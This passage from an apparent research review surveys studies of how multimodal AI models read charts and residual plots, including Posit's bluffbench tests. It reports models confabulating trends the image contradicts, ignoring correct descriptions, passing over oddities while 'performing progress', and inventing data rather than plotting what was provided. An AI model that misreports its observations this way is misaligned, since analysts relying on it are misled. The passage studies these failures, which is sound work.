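In *Do you "see" what I "see"?*, Evans, Naiman and colleagues (2026) tested how well the smaller models of the GPT-5.4, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 families handle scientific figures that contain several charts. They asked over 33,000 questions about 200 simulated figures. As the number of panels grew, the cheapest GPT and Claude models became markedly worse at naming the type of chart in a panel, while the Gemini model and a GPT model with more reasoning stayed about as accurate. The stable accuracy of those two models is encouraging for lineups, but every question concerned either the layout of the figure or a single panel, so none required a model to compare the contents of panels.

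*Seeing vs. Counting* (Liu, November 2026) separates a model's errors in reading a picture from those it makes afterwards. Liu asked pairs of questions about the same drawing, a grid of dots joined by lines. One pair, for example, asked for the number of routes between two corners and the number of ways to connect all the dots without forming a loop. The model also had to write down which dots were joined, so Liu could check its reading separately from its answer. Of the 144 errors that Gemini 3.8 Flash made when reasoning in words, 115 followed a perfect reading of the drawing.

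When the grids were larger and the model could write code, misreading the image, rather than miscalculation, limited its accuracy. It missed 2.8% of the horizontal lines and 0.8% of the vertical ones. Repeating the reading helped little because the model tended to miss the same lines again. Liu then had it read a rotated copy and check close-ups wherever the two readings disagreed. It read 86 of 96 grids perfectly this way, compared with 57 when the second reading used the upright image.

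Both ideas would suit residual plots. A researcher could ask an AI model whether the points at the left edge lie mostly above or below zero, then ask what is wrong with the fitted model. If the first answer is right and the second is wrong, the AI has read the plot correctly but misdiagnosed the fitted model. Since repeated runs on one lineup tend to produce the same errors, a second run should use a changed image, such as one with the panels rearranged or every plot flipped from left to right. Flipping reverses the direction of a fan shape but does not change which panel is the odd one out.

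### The perceptual steps in a lineup

To choose correctly from a lineup for the right reason, a model has to carry out several steps, and these experiments cover them unevenly.

| Step | Closest experiment | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the panels apart | Questions about figures with many panels | Yes |
| See a bend in a cloud of points | Parabolas and types of curve | Yes, but not in residuals |
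| See that the spread changes | None of these | No |
| Compare the clouds in 20 panels | Grids of icons | Only with simple items |
| Allow for chance differences between panels | None of these | No |
| Report the right panel | Grids with and without labels | Yes |
| Recognise that nothing stands out | Absent targets and identical pairs | Yes, but not with plots |

FUGU and the experiment with blank charts both include curves and outliers, but neither tests whether a multimodal model can detect points that scatter more widely on one side of a plot than the other. This pattern indicates unequal variance, one of the most common faults in a regression. A multimodal model's skill with curves does not show whether it can detect unequal variance.

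The larger gap is that the null plots in a lineup differ from one another by chance, while the other items in a grid of icons are all identical. Any difference in the grid therefore identifies the answer, but in a lineup the observer has to find the panel that differs from the null plots more than they differ from one another. A model could notice every small difference between the panels and still choose the wrong one.

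## Chart-reading benchmarks and what they leave out

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare AI models. Chart-reading benchmarks cover a wider range of charts than most perception experiments, and many of those charts resemble the ones people see at work. If the benchmark questions required a model to separate real patterns from chance ones, analysts could look up which models do it well.

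Most of the questions are of five kinds. The table gives an item of each, in simplified wording.

| Skill | Sample item |
|---|---|
| Reading a value | What was the unemployment rate in Indiana in 2015? |
| Describing a trend | True or false: the two variables in this scatter plot rise together. |
| Combining several steps | On average, how much faster was Hurricane Alberto than Hurricane Claudette? |
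| Seeing through a misleading design | Does phone brand A have more than half of the market? |
| Interpreting uncertainty | How badly will the forecast hurricane damage an oil platform at this spot? |

### Values and trends

The Indiana question comes from the Visualization Literacy Assessment Test (VLAT), which has 53 multiple-choice items on 12 types of chart. Its designers meant it for people, but it has become a common test of multimodal models, and scores have risen quickly. *Benchmarking Visual Language Models on Standardized Visualization Literacy Tests* (Pandey and Ottley, 2025) tested four models from 2024 on the VLAT. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 67.9% of the questions correctly.

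*LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, published in June 2026, used new charts and questions written on the same plan, so that models could not answer from memory. Gemini 3 Flash scored 94%, GPT-5.2 Pro 91% and Claude Opus 4.5 80%. Claude's score is probably too low, because the model tended to explain its answers instead of giving a single letter, and the scoring program marked some correct answers wrong as a result.

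The researchers conclude that these models exceed human levels of visualization literacy. The comparison is only rough because the human results come from the original test, which used different charts and questions. Still, some of the gaps are large. All three models always got the scatter-plot trend question right, compared with 52% of people, about what guessing would produce. The models found the anomaly in a scatter plot in 83% to 100% of attempts, compared with 42% for people.

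The models did badly, however, at reading one value from a scatter plot. The program scored Claude at 0%, Gemini at 7% and GPT-5.2 at 33%, while guessing among the four options would give 25%. A model that scores well below the guessing rate is probably repeating one mistake, unless the item is faulty.

### Where models and people go wrong

Two observers with the same average score can fail on different questions. In *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models*, Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences using CHART-6, a collection of 851 items from six tests. Five of the tests, including VLAT, came from research on people, and the sixth was a subset of a popular AI benchmark. Eight models attempted every item ten times, and GPT-4V performed best.

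For each item, Verma and colleagues calculated the proportion of correct answers from people and from a model, then correlated the two sets of proportions across items. Human results are noisy, so even a perfect imitation of people would not reach a correlation of one. To estimate the highest achievable correlation, the researchers split the human participants at random into two halves and measured how well the halves agreed, correcting for their smaller size. This ceiling was about 0.9 or higher on every test. GPT-4V's correlation with people ranged from 0.21 to 0.55.

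When the researchers grouped the questions into six broad categories, the correlation rose to 0.94. GPT-4V and people therefore did poorly on the same kinds of task but often missed different questions. If newer models are similar, lineups that people find easy may not be easy for them. Verma and colleagues note that frontier models can now solve many complex chart questions, but did not compare those models' errors with people's.

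Yang and Chen (2025), in *GPT-5 Model Corrected GPT-4V's Chart Reading Errors, Not Prompting*, tested newer models on 107 CHART-6 items that GPT-4V had got wrong every time. Selecting GPT-4V's failures almost guaranteed that the newer models would improve on it, so the comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4o is more informative. GPT-5 scored roughly 20 to 40 percentage points higher than GPT-4o. It got about 80% of the selected VLAT items right, and slightly more on a short test of graph literacy.

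GPT-5 consistently failed only one of the graph-literacy questions, and its answer to that one was arguably more accurate than the official answer. The question was roughly what percentage of cancer deaths were due to three types of cancer. The official answer was 25, and GPT-5 answered 24, which is closer to the heights of the bars.

### Questions with several steps

The question about the two hurricanes in the table comes from HOLF, a bar-chart test that remained difficult even for GPT-5. To compare the hurricanes, a model has to read two values and subtract one from the other, so a wrong answer could come from a misread bar or from bad arithmetic.

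*PlotChain* (Ravishankara, 2026) separates these errors by scoring intermediate values as well as final ones. The benchmark has 450 engineering plots of 15 kinds, and the software that draws each plot also calculates the exact answers. One kind shows how strongly a filter passes signals of different frequencies. The model has to find the peak of the curve, then the two frequencies at which the curve is three decibels below the peak, and give the difference between them.

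In January 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro got every final value right on 72.0% of the plots, GPT-4.1 on 68.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 61.3% and GPT-4o on 32.4%. All four read the resistance off a straight line perfectly, but they got only 7% to 23% of the final values right on the filter plots. Newer models exist, but the scoring method would also suit residual plots.

In *Generating Statistical Charts with Validation-Driven LLM Workflows*, Poličar, Pevcin and Zupan (2026) used an AI model to draw 1,500 charts from 74 public data sets and write 30,003 questions about them. The best of 16 multimodal models answered about 94% correctly. The top scores by question type were above 99% for questions about the parts of a chart (such as its axes and legend), 92% for extracting values and 90% for reasoning.

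Some of the remaining errors may be in the answer key, since an AI model wrote the answers and a smaller one marked the responses. The models also received a description of the data with each chart. They could have guessed some answers from the description alone, but without a blank-image condition, we can't tell how many. "Statistical" here means that the charts display data. The five question types cover chart parts, values, comparisons, trends and reasoning, but not statistical testing.

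### Misleading charts

The phone-brand question comes from CALVI, a test of critical thinking about charts. Most of its items use a misleading chart, such as one with an inappropriate scale, so a quick reading leads to the wrong answer. The best model in Pandey and Ottley's 2024 study got 30.0% of these items right, compared with an average of 39% for people.

The June 2026 study used a harder task. The researchers gave models 2,855 misleading charts and a list of design flaws with definitions, and asked which flaws each chart had. They mixed in 285 charts from which they had removed the flaw, and told the models to return an empty list if they found nothing wrong. The table compares the results with the literacy scores. Each rate is the study's total count of incorrectly reported flaws divided by the number of charts.

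| | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the modified VLAT | 80% | 91% | 94% |
| Incorrect flaws per misleading chart | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Incorrect flaws per corrected chart | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

Removing the real flaw did not make the models report fewer false ones. Some of these reports may be defensible, since the most common one, that the chart was too small, is a matter of opinion. Even so, the figures are a reason for caution when showing a model a residual plot with a list of possible faults, because the list may encourage the model to pick one.

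Claude was the best of the three at naming the real flaws, despite its lower literacy score. The researchers had expected the opposite because they assumed a model good at reading charts would also be good at criticizing them.

### Displays of uncertainty

Hurricane forecasters often draw a cone around a storm's predicted path. The cone widens with time because the storm's position becomes harder to predict, but people tend to read a wider cone as a stronger storm. *Do Large Language Models Reason About Uncertainty Like Humans?*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, tests whether GPT-4o makes the same mistake. Their 2026 benchmark, UnReason, uses 880 forecast images and the responses of 300 people from two earlier experiments.

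GPT-4o rated the likely damage to an oil platform from a forecast storm on a scale from 1 to 7, then answered general questions about what the forecast display meant. It correctly answered that the width of the forecast cone represents uncertainty, not the storm's strength. But for platforms on the predicted path, it rated the damage about 0.6 points higher at 48 hours than at 24, as though the storm had grown. The ratings should have fallen, because the storm was less likely to pass over that exact spot at 48 hours. They did fall when the forecast appeared as a set of possible tracks instead of a cone.

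A multimodal model might likewise explain correctly that small samples produce chance patterns, yet still diagnose a fault from 20 scattered points. A text-only test of its statistical knowledge would not reveal this error. UnReason also suggests a remedy, because a short explanation in the prompt could change how GPT-4o interpreted the cone.

Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4o after trying six models on part of the benchmark, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. Several gave plausible explanations, but their ratings did not change with differences between the images. Only GPT-4o's ratings varied with the time, the location of the platform and the type of display.

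### Measuring an image instead of looking at it

Newer models can use software to examine an image, which changes what a chart benchmark measures. In *VIALS*, Lau, Udumulla and colleagues (2026) assembled 161 questions about images that biologists use at work, such as microscope pictures and plots of cell measurements. They report that scientists in the relevant fields find the questions straightforward.

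Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gives models the same questions along with tools for running code and inspecting images. Each model attempts every question three times and gets credit only if all three answers are right. On 6 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 103 questions (64%), two more than GPT-6 Astra.

The strict scoring shows differences in consistency that a single run would obscure. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro each solved about three-quarters of the questions at least once, but Astra solved 63% every time and Kimi only 45%. Kimi therefore gave both right and wrong answers on roughly 30% of the questions, and Astra on about 12%. An analyst who asked Kimi a question only once could not tell whether it was one of those 30%.

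Artificial Analysis also published step-by-step records of how models reached their answers. One question shows an image of a gel in which proteins have separated by molecular weight, with a scale at the side. The model has to find a faint spot labelled 22 and estimate its weight in kilodaltons (kDa). The correct range is 40 to 50 kDa.

- GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image fourfold, looked at it and gave the right answer after six turns. It measured nothing.
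- Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 18 turns. It measured the positions of the reference marks and calculated a weight of 48.7 kDa for the spot, 49.7 for the tip of the arrow pointing to it, and 53.0 for the printed label.
- Grok 4.7 took 27 turns and viewed 20 images, drawing grids and reference lines. It answered 50 to 70.

Grok seems to have located the label and the arrow instead of the spot. Its reference lines could not correct this, because precise measurement helps only when a model measures the right thing. More tool use did not reliably help across the whole benchmark either. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59%, although Claude used tools 3.6 times as often.

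Tools also complicate a test of plot reading. A model that can run code could recover the points' coordinates from a residual plot and calculate a test statistic. That might be an excellent way to find a fault, but a correct answer would no longer show that the model can recognize one from the image alone. Researchers who want to measure perception should withhold the tools or test the model both with and without them.

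### Showing a pattern and ruling out chance

The benchmarks cover a wide range of skills, but the sample questions at the start of this section are all about what the chart shows or forecasts, not whether random variation could have produced the pattern.

If a scatter plot has a correlation of 0.3, the correct answer to a trend question is that the two variables rise together, whether the plot has ten points or 100. But pure noise would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about 40% of the time with ten points and only about once in 400 plots with 100 points. In a 20-panel lineup, an ideal observer looking for the strongest trend would almost never choose the ten-point plot but would choose the 100-point plot about 95% of the time.

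One practical reason for the omission is that a benchmark needs an answer key, and the chart itself usually determines the correct answers. But whether a pattern exceeds chance depends on the process that produced the data, which is unknown for most charts from newspapers and public data sets. Researchers who simulate their data know that process, but PlotChain's questions, for example, are still about values on the curve.

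Several benchmark tasks come close to statistical diagnosis but do not test it. Verma and colleagues have a category called statistical inference, but its questions are about the strength of trends or the presence of clusters and do not involve comparing these patterns with noise. The June 2026 study drew on a catalogue of misleading designs that includes charts that conceal uncertainty, but the researchers left those charts out because experts disagree about when a chart should show it. UnReason is entirely about uncertainty, but its displays show the uncertainty explicitly, which a residual plot does not.

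*Understanding Visual Representation of Linear Models* (Xu, Son and Stigler, 2025) is the closest match in subject matter. Xu, Son and Stigler gave GPT-4, GPT-4o and 23 statistics students questions about the idea that data consist of a model plus error. On a scatter plot with a fitted line, both AI models always identified the vertical distances from the points to the line as the error. When shown the same points with two different lines and asked which line left more error, GPT-4o was right in all five attempts and GPT-4 in one, while 22 of the 23 students were right.

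This question asks about the size of a fitted model's residuals, not their pattern. The straight line through the tyre data, for example, leaves small residuals that follow a clear curve, while a correct model can leave large residuals if the data are noisy. An AI model could therefore answer every question about the size of residuals and still be unable to detect misspecification.

Xu and colleagues also found that both AI models could correctly define the intercept as the line's height where x is zero, but often misread it on a plot. In 70% of attempts, they gave the height at the plot's left edge, where x was not zero. Many students made the same mistake.

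The CLEAR Data Assessment is a partial exception to the pattern, because it includes questions that cannot be answered from the graph, and the right response is to say so. *Artificial Incompetence*, by Graczyk, Hunt and Rao, compared six AI tools with 1,084 students on the assessment. The two versions of Gemini scored 91% overall, and the ChatGPT and Copilot tools scored 76% to 79%. On the questions that could not be answered from the graph, ChatGPT and Copilot scored 55%, and their explanations suggested that they were using outside information. Students scored 36.8% on those questions.

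An observer who may be looking at a lineup that contains only null plots must be able to decline to draw a conclusion. But a graph can also fail to settle a question for reasons unrelated to chance. For example, a chart of average exam scores at two schools cannot show which school has better teachers, however many pupils it covers. A model could learn to notice this kind of missing information without learning how much ten random points vary.

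### Chart skill as a predictor of diagnostic skill

Benchmark scores may still help in choosing a model to check residual plots, because a test can predict a skill it does not measure. A model that cannot detect a bend cannot judge whether the bend is real, and the models that read charts best may also be the best at diagnosis. Yang and Chen's results offer some support for this, since GPT-5 beat GPT-4o on all five of the tests they used.

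Researchers could check by giving many models the same chart benchmark and the same lineups with known faults, then correlating the scores. A high correlation would not be enough, however, because newer and larger models tend to do better at almost everything. Chart scores would have to predict lineup scores among models of similar general ability. A partial correlation estimates this:

$$r_{CL\cdot G}=\frac{r_{CL}-r_{CG}\,r_{LG}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{CG}^2)(1-r_{LG}^2)}}$$

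Here *C* is the chart score, *L* the lineup score and *G* the score on a test of general ability without images. Suppose the chart and lineup scores correlate at 0.7 and each correlates at 0.8 with general ability. The partial correlation is then only 0.17, so the chart benchmark would add little to a text-only test in predicting the lineup score.

The study would also need many models. With 16, the number Poličar and colleagues tested, an observed correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.8. The benchmark should be hard enough to separate the models, which rules out VLAT now that the best scores are above 90%. VIALS leaves more room for scores to differ, but a model might fail on it because it lacks knowledge of biology.

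The correlation between chart-reading scores and diagnostic performance has to hold for false alarms as well as correct choices, because an analyst needs an AI model that finds real faults without flagging sound fitted models. A high chart-reading score may not identify one. In the June 2026 study, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest literacy score but also reported the most nonexistent flaws.

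## Tests in which the plot contradicts what the AI expects

Most charts look roughly the way a knowledgeable reader would expect, so a multimodal model can often describe one correctly without using the image. If a plot shows the opposite of what the model expects, the model has to use the image to describe it correctly.

Posit, a company that makes data-analysis software, has built two tests of this kind. While working on AI agents that write code, draw plots and interpret them, its developers had noticed that the agents overlooked evidence that conflicted with their expectations.

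### Reversed cars and invented students

*When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see* (Couch and Altman, 2025) introduced Posit's first test, bluffbench. The test's 11 hardest samples use well-known data sets that probably appear many times in the models' training data. One of them, mtcars, lists the horsepower and fuel economy of 32 cars. Before the AI starts, hidden code subtracts each car's horsepower from the highest value, 335. The Honda Civic's 52 horsepower becomes 283, and the most powerful car, a Maserati, gets zero. The correlation between horsepower and fuel economy changes from −0.78 to +0.78, so the points now clearly rise from left to right.

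The user then asks the AI to plot fuel economy against horsepower and describe the result. The AI writes the plotting code and receives the image. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all reported that fuel economy falls as horsepower rises. The image shows no such pattern, so this is a confabulation. It is also a failure to update, because the models kept their expectation after the plot contradicted it.

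Another 13 samples use new data with suggestive variable names, so the AI can have expectations about the subject but cannot remember the data. Posit's *bluffbench* page gives the code for one sample, which has 75 invented students. They study 2 to 35 hours a week, and their exam scores average 62, except that those who study 20 to 25 hours score 28 points higher. The names suggest that scores rise gradually with study time, but the plot shows a flat band with a cluster of points high above it.

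Neutral controls show simple patterns with names such as x and y. If an AI reads these correctly but misreads the altered car data, its expectations are the likely cause. In the November 2025 results, the three models scored about 10% or less on the altered data, 50% to 65% on the data with suggestive names, and 67% to 85% on the neutral controls.

According to the *bluffbench* documentation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades every answer against a written description of what the plot shows. Some answers are hard to grade. In its own answer about the students, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the high-scoring cluster but added that students who studied more scored slightly better on average. That remark was probably true, because the cluster lies a little to the right of centre, which gives the simulated data a correlation of about 0.16. But it may look like Sonnet 4.5 was describing the trend it expected.

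### A correct description that the AI ignored

In *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere*, Altman and Couch (2026) checked whether the models simply could not read plots. They tested newer models on the neutral plots, both in the usual way and with the image alone.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes the plotting code | 92% | 85% | 100% |
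| AI receives only the image | 100% | 87% | 97% |

The three models could evidently read simple patterns. But when Altman and Couch altered a well-known data set so that larger diamonds cost less, none of them ever reported that price fell with size.

They then tried several ways to correct the errors:

- In the memo condition, the AI first described only the visual elements of the plot, as if it knew nothing about the subject, and then wrote its interpretation.
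- In the extended-thinking condition, Claude Opus 4.5 also had up to 2,000 tokens (pieces of text) for reasoning before it answered.
- In the "model-in-the-middle" condition, a separate instance of the same AI described the plot without access to the conversation, and the main instance based its answer on that description.

None of these raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on the altered data above about 10%. The memo did raise its accuracy on the suggestively named data, to 92%.

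The best evidence about the cause comes from the separate instance, which correctly described the falling trend in the altered diamonds data. The main instance received this description as text but still reported a rising trend, so misreading the plot can't explain its error.

Altman and Couch also tried inserting the correct description at the start of the main instance's reply. The score rose, but mostly because the grader gave credit for the inserted text, which the AI often ignored. Tests of diagnostic plots could have the same problem. If an AI describes a curve correctly but then wrongly concludes that the variance is unequal, a lenient grader might mark the whole answer correct.

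Telling the AI to look at the plot and set aside prior knowledge made little difference to the main instance. Altman and Couch want a data-analysis agent to use context without letting it replace the evidence, because an analysis usually depends on knowing what the variables mean.

### From 9% to 73%

In June 2026, Posit reported that newer models were much better at reading the altered data. The table shows each model that set a record.

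| Model | Released | Score on altered data |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33% |
| Gemma 4 26B | March 2026 | 39% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 73% |

With three runs on each of 11 data sets, there are 33 answers per model, so these percentages correspond to 3, 4, 11, 13, 22 and 24 correct answers. Fable 5 therefore leads Gemini 3.5 Flash by only two answers, but the rise since 2025 is much too large to be luck. Even if the three runs always agreed and each data set counted only once, an increase from one to eight correct answers out of 11 would have a p-value below 0.01.

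Fable 5's top score includes answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's safety software sends Opus 4.8 the requests that it classifies as related to certain subjects, including biology. Almost all the samples counted as Fable 5 failures had triggered the biology filter, so Opus 4.8 had answered them. Fable 5 might have scored much higher without the filter. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several other independent testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

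The harness, the software that supplies the AI's prompts and tools, also affects the results. Bluffbench normally uses a minimal harness with a single plotting tool. When Posit ran the suggestively named samples in its own product, Posit Assistant, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 scored higher, but the smaller Haiku 4.5 did not. An AI can also fail before it reads the plot. Gemini 3 Pro often made up data to plot instead of using the data provided, so Altman and Couch distrusted its scores.

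### Subtle faults in realistic sessions

Most models did not fall for the trick in longer, messier conversations, although Posit's developers had suspected they would. The developers also reversed the trick by asking models to transform some data and then showing them a plot of the original relationship. The models reliably noted that the data in the plot looked untransformed. This makes it less likely that the higher bluffbench scores came from memorizing the test.

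The successor, Posit's bluffbench2, therefore uses subtler faults of the kind that occur in real data, such as a stuck sensor, swapped columns or mixed units. The AI works as a coding assistant and does a few routine tasks first. Automatic reminders clutter the messages, as they do in many commercial products. The user then asks for a plot, which contains the fault.

In one sample, the user asks for a plot of patients' body mass index and cholesterol. About 30 points lie exactly on a straight line through an otherwise noisy cloud, because somebody used a formula to fill in cholesterol values missing from one study site. An analyst who missed this would treat calculated values as measurements and could be too confident about the relationship.

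The AI earns a full point if it mentions the fault without prompting, and half a point if it does so only when the user asks what it sees in the plot. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash shared the top score of 16%. No OpenAI model reached 10% (Altman and Couch, 2026, *AI Newsletter*). Because of the half points, an AI that scored 16% could have noticed anywhere from 16% of the faults, all unprompted, to 32%, all only when asked.

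The AIs sometimes added a fitted line to a plot without being asked, and they noticed far fewer faults when they did. Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each noticed about a quarter of the faults in plots without a line. In plots with one, Fable 5 noticed none and Gemini 3.5 Flash noticed under a tenth. A line could cover some of the points or steer the AI towards describing the overall trend. But the AIs chose when to add a line, and they may have done so mainly in plots whose faults were harder to see. Researchers could test whether the line is responsible by showing AIs the same plots with and without it. Until then, it is sensible to have an AI look at the plot without a line first.

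### Expectations or eyesight?

Altman and Couch attributed failures on bluffbench to the models' expectations, but they attribute failures on bluffbench2 to the models' poor visual perception. Both explanations could be right, because a reversed trend is much easier to notice than 30 aligned points.

The January evidence that expectations influence the models is strong. The same models read neutral plots well, and one still followed its expectation after receiving a correct description in words.

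The July evidence that the models see plots poorly is weaker. An earlier version of the cholesterol plot had about 50 aligned points instead of 30, and Opus 4.8 consistently noticed them. Other models also tended to mention faults when these were more obvious. Altman and Couch infer that the models would have mentioned the fainter faults too if they had seen them. But the models may have seen the fainter faults and not mentioned them, since Altman and Couch also believe that the models tend to pass over oddities. They describe this tendency as performing progress, or writing as if the analysis were going smoothly.

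The January experiments suggest a better test. Researchers could give the cholesterol plot to a fresh instance of the AI and ask whether any points lie exactly on a straight line, mixing in similar plots without such points. If the fresh instance usually answers correctly, the AI can see the fault, and something about the original session keeps the AI from reporting it. If the fresh instance does no better than chance, the pattern is too faint for the AI to detect.

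When an AI misreads a residual plot, the remedy depends on the cause. If the AI's expectations led to the error, an analyst could have a separate instance describe the plot and compare the two accounts. A larger image or a numerical check is more likely to help if the AI could not make out the plot's details.

### Limits of Posit's evidence

Posit assumes that human data scientists would score close to 100% on bluffbench but has not published a test of this. The assumption is plausible for the cars. *Seeing What You Believe or Believing What You See?* (2022) found that people overestimate the correlation in a scatterplot by about 0.1 when it shows a relationship they believe in. A shift of that size would not make a correlation of +0.78 look negative.

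Expectations can influence how people read a chart more when the evidence is less clear. *Contextualization or Rationalization?* (2026) used charts with two patterns of roughly equal strength and found that people's beliefs about cause and effect influenced which one they identified as the main pattern. A human score would be especially useful for bluffbench2, since Posit expects only attentive analysts to do well on it.

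The first test is also small and public, so newer models may have trained on its questions and answers. Posit notes that a model might behave differently if it recognizes the test. The experiments with new tricks reduce this concern but do not remove it, because the models could have learned more generally that plots in such conversations are often misleading.

Posit also has a commercial interest in the results. Its assistant pauses often so the user can check its work, and evidence that AIs misread plots supports that design. The comparison that favoured Posit Assistant is hard to check independently because the software that assembles its prompts is not open source. However, Posit published the code and full transcripts for bluffbench, and it promptly reported that other companies' models had improved, even though that improvement weakens the case for frequent pauses.

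### Five-legged animals

Expectations can also mislead models when the image isn't a plot. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) gave five multimodal models altered images of familiar things, such as a puma with five legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes, and asked neutral counting questions. The models always counted correctly in the original images, but were right 17% of the time on average in the altered ones, where 76% of their answers matched the usual count.

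As in Posit's experiments, the models seem to have had the information they needed to answer correctly. A linear probe on models' vision encoders could identify the number of legs with 95% accuracy, although this doesn't prove that the models could use that information. Removing the background raised average accuracy in the main test from 17% to 38%, perhaps because the subjects became harder to recognize. Asking the models to double-check, or to rely only on the image, barely helped. One model, o4-mini, could enlarge and crop images with tools, but it used them for only 30% of the questions, and its accuracy rose by about two percentage points.

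One of Vo and colleagues' tasks looks a little like a lineup. They drew grids in which the number of dots or tally marks per cell increased towards the centre, then changed the number in one cell. The models counted the contents of that cell correctly 22% of the time, and more than half of their wrong answers matched the surrounding pattern. The models could not have memorised these answers, because the researchers had invented the grids. If the rest of an image can create an expectation, the 19 null plots in a lineup might lead an AI to describe the data plot as if it resembled them. However, some of the errors may simply have come from reading a neighbouring cell, which often contains the expected number.

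*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) found that the problem persists in newer models. It tested 16 of them on 554 pairs of original and altered images, and average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the originals to 49.5% on the altered images. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 96.9% to 47.5%. People scored 97.5% on the altered images, but this figure comes from majority votes among 25 people, so a typical individual would probably score lower.

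The models wrongly gave the usual count for about two-thirds of the images in which the researchers had removed a part, such as one of an animal's legs, but for only about a quarter to a third of those with an extra part. Reporting a fan shape in evenly spread residuals is a similar error, because the AI reports an expected feature that is absent.

A warning that some images were altered raised average accuracy only to 53.8%. Letting four of the models reason before answering added about four points. The main test had reasoning switched off, while the top bluffbench scores came from models with it switched on, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, progress with altered plots may not extend to every kind of image.

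A closer look does not always help either. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave models close-ups of the altered part of an image. This improved the answers of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but did little for several open models and made some of them worse.

### Conclusions that come before the plot

An AI that checks residual plots at work often has context beyond its general knowledge that could influence how it reads them. The user may have suggested a diagnosis, or the AI may have reached one from an earlier plot. Anchoring is the influence of an earlier value, statement or conclusion on a later judgement.

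*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested ten AI agents on text questions about fictional worlds, which the agents answered using a search tool. When the user suggested a wrong answer at the start, accuracy fell by more than 40 percentage points for two versions of GPT-5.6 but did not fall for Claude Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. An analyst who asks whether a residual plot shows unequal variance may therefore get a less reliable answer from some AIs than one who asks what the plot shows.

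Each search returned one document supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer. Putting the wrong document first made nine of the ten agents measurably more likely to adopt its answer, by 8 to 66 percentage points. With the wrong document first, one agent, MiniMax M2.5, still adopted the wrong answer in 66% of the trials in which it opened the right document.

When the researchers supplied all the documents at once, their order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models. A single residual plot also presents all its evidence at once, which may limit anchoring. But an analyst usually looks at several plots in turn, and an AI that diagnoses unequal variance from the first may stick with that diagnosis when a later plot shows that the statistical model left out a curve.

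*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested whether AI models revise a conclusion as new facts arrive, using made-up words so that general knowledge could not help. Nearly all of the nine models were more accurate when a new fact supported their previous answer than when it overturned it. This gap alone doesn't show that the models weighed the facts unfairly, because a model that always repeated its last answer would show the same gap. Stronger evidence is that several models correctly identified a new fact as weakening the conclusion but kept the conclusion anyway. Similarly, the main instance in Posit's diamond experiment received a correct description and did not act on it.

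Anchoring could weaken systems that use plots to check calculations. In *Do the Numbers Match the Plot?* (2026), GPT-5.1 receives a statistical finding along with a chart and decides whether to keep, qualify or reconsider the finding. It has to name the feature of the chart that led to its decision, which makes the decision easier to check. But the finding could influence what it reports about the chart. Earlier models hardly ever mentioned a mismatch between a chart and the accompanying numbers. Researchers could measure the finding's influence by replacing it with a false one, keeping the chart the same, and checking whether the description of the chart changes.

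### When it is reasonable to keep an expectation

Keeping to an expectation is not always a mistake. A single reading of a plot can be wrong, and an expectation may rest on a great deal of earlier evidence. Suppose an AI looks at the car data and the points appear to rise. Either somebody has altered the data or the AI has misread the plot. If *a* is the probability, before looking, that the data are altered, and *e* is the probability of misreading the direction of the trend, the odds that the data really are altered are

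$$\frac{a\,(1-e)}{(1-a)\,e}$$

If one copy of the data in 1,000 is altered and an AI misreads 2% of trends, a plot that appears to contradict its expectations is about 20 times as likely to be an ordinary plot it has misread as a plot of altered data. If the AI misreads only one trend in 100,000, altered data are about 100 times as likely as a misreading. An AI that misreads plots more often should therefore rely more on its expectations. Some of the 2025 models got up to a third of the neutral plots wrong, so they had reason to doubt their readings.

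The right balance also depends on how common the surprising explanation is. Hardly anyone secretly alters famous data sets, but fitted models often have faults. For example, 30% of straight-line fits might miss a curve, and the AI might report a curve in 98% of those fits and 2% of sound ones. The odds would then be 21 to 1 that a reported curve is real, so an AI that dismissed it as a misreading would usually be wrong.

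Anchoring can be reasonable for similar reasons. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) asked an open AI model to estimate quantities after showing it an arbitrary number. The number had no effect on estimates of known facts, but it almost completely determined estimates of invented quantities. Bose points out that the AI had no other information about the invented quantities, so using the number may have been rational.

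The AIs could reasonably have doubted that horsepower improves fuel economy, but their answers about the cars were still unjustified because the user had asked what the plot showed. They should have said that the points appear to rise, noted that this contradicts what is known about these cars, and suggested checking the horsepower column. Instead, they reported a clear negative trend, which hid the conflict from the user.

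An AI can reasonably use its knowledge of the subject to diagnose a model from a residual plot, but its description of the points should depend only on the image. Researchers can check this by showing the AI the same plot with different labels. Its description of the points should stay the same, even if its diagnosis changes.

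## Finding misspecification with numbers instead of pictures

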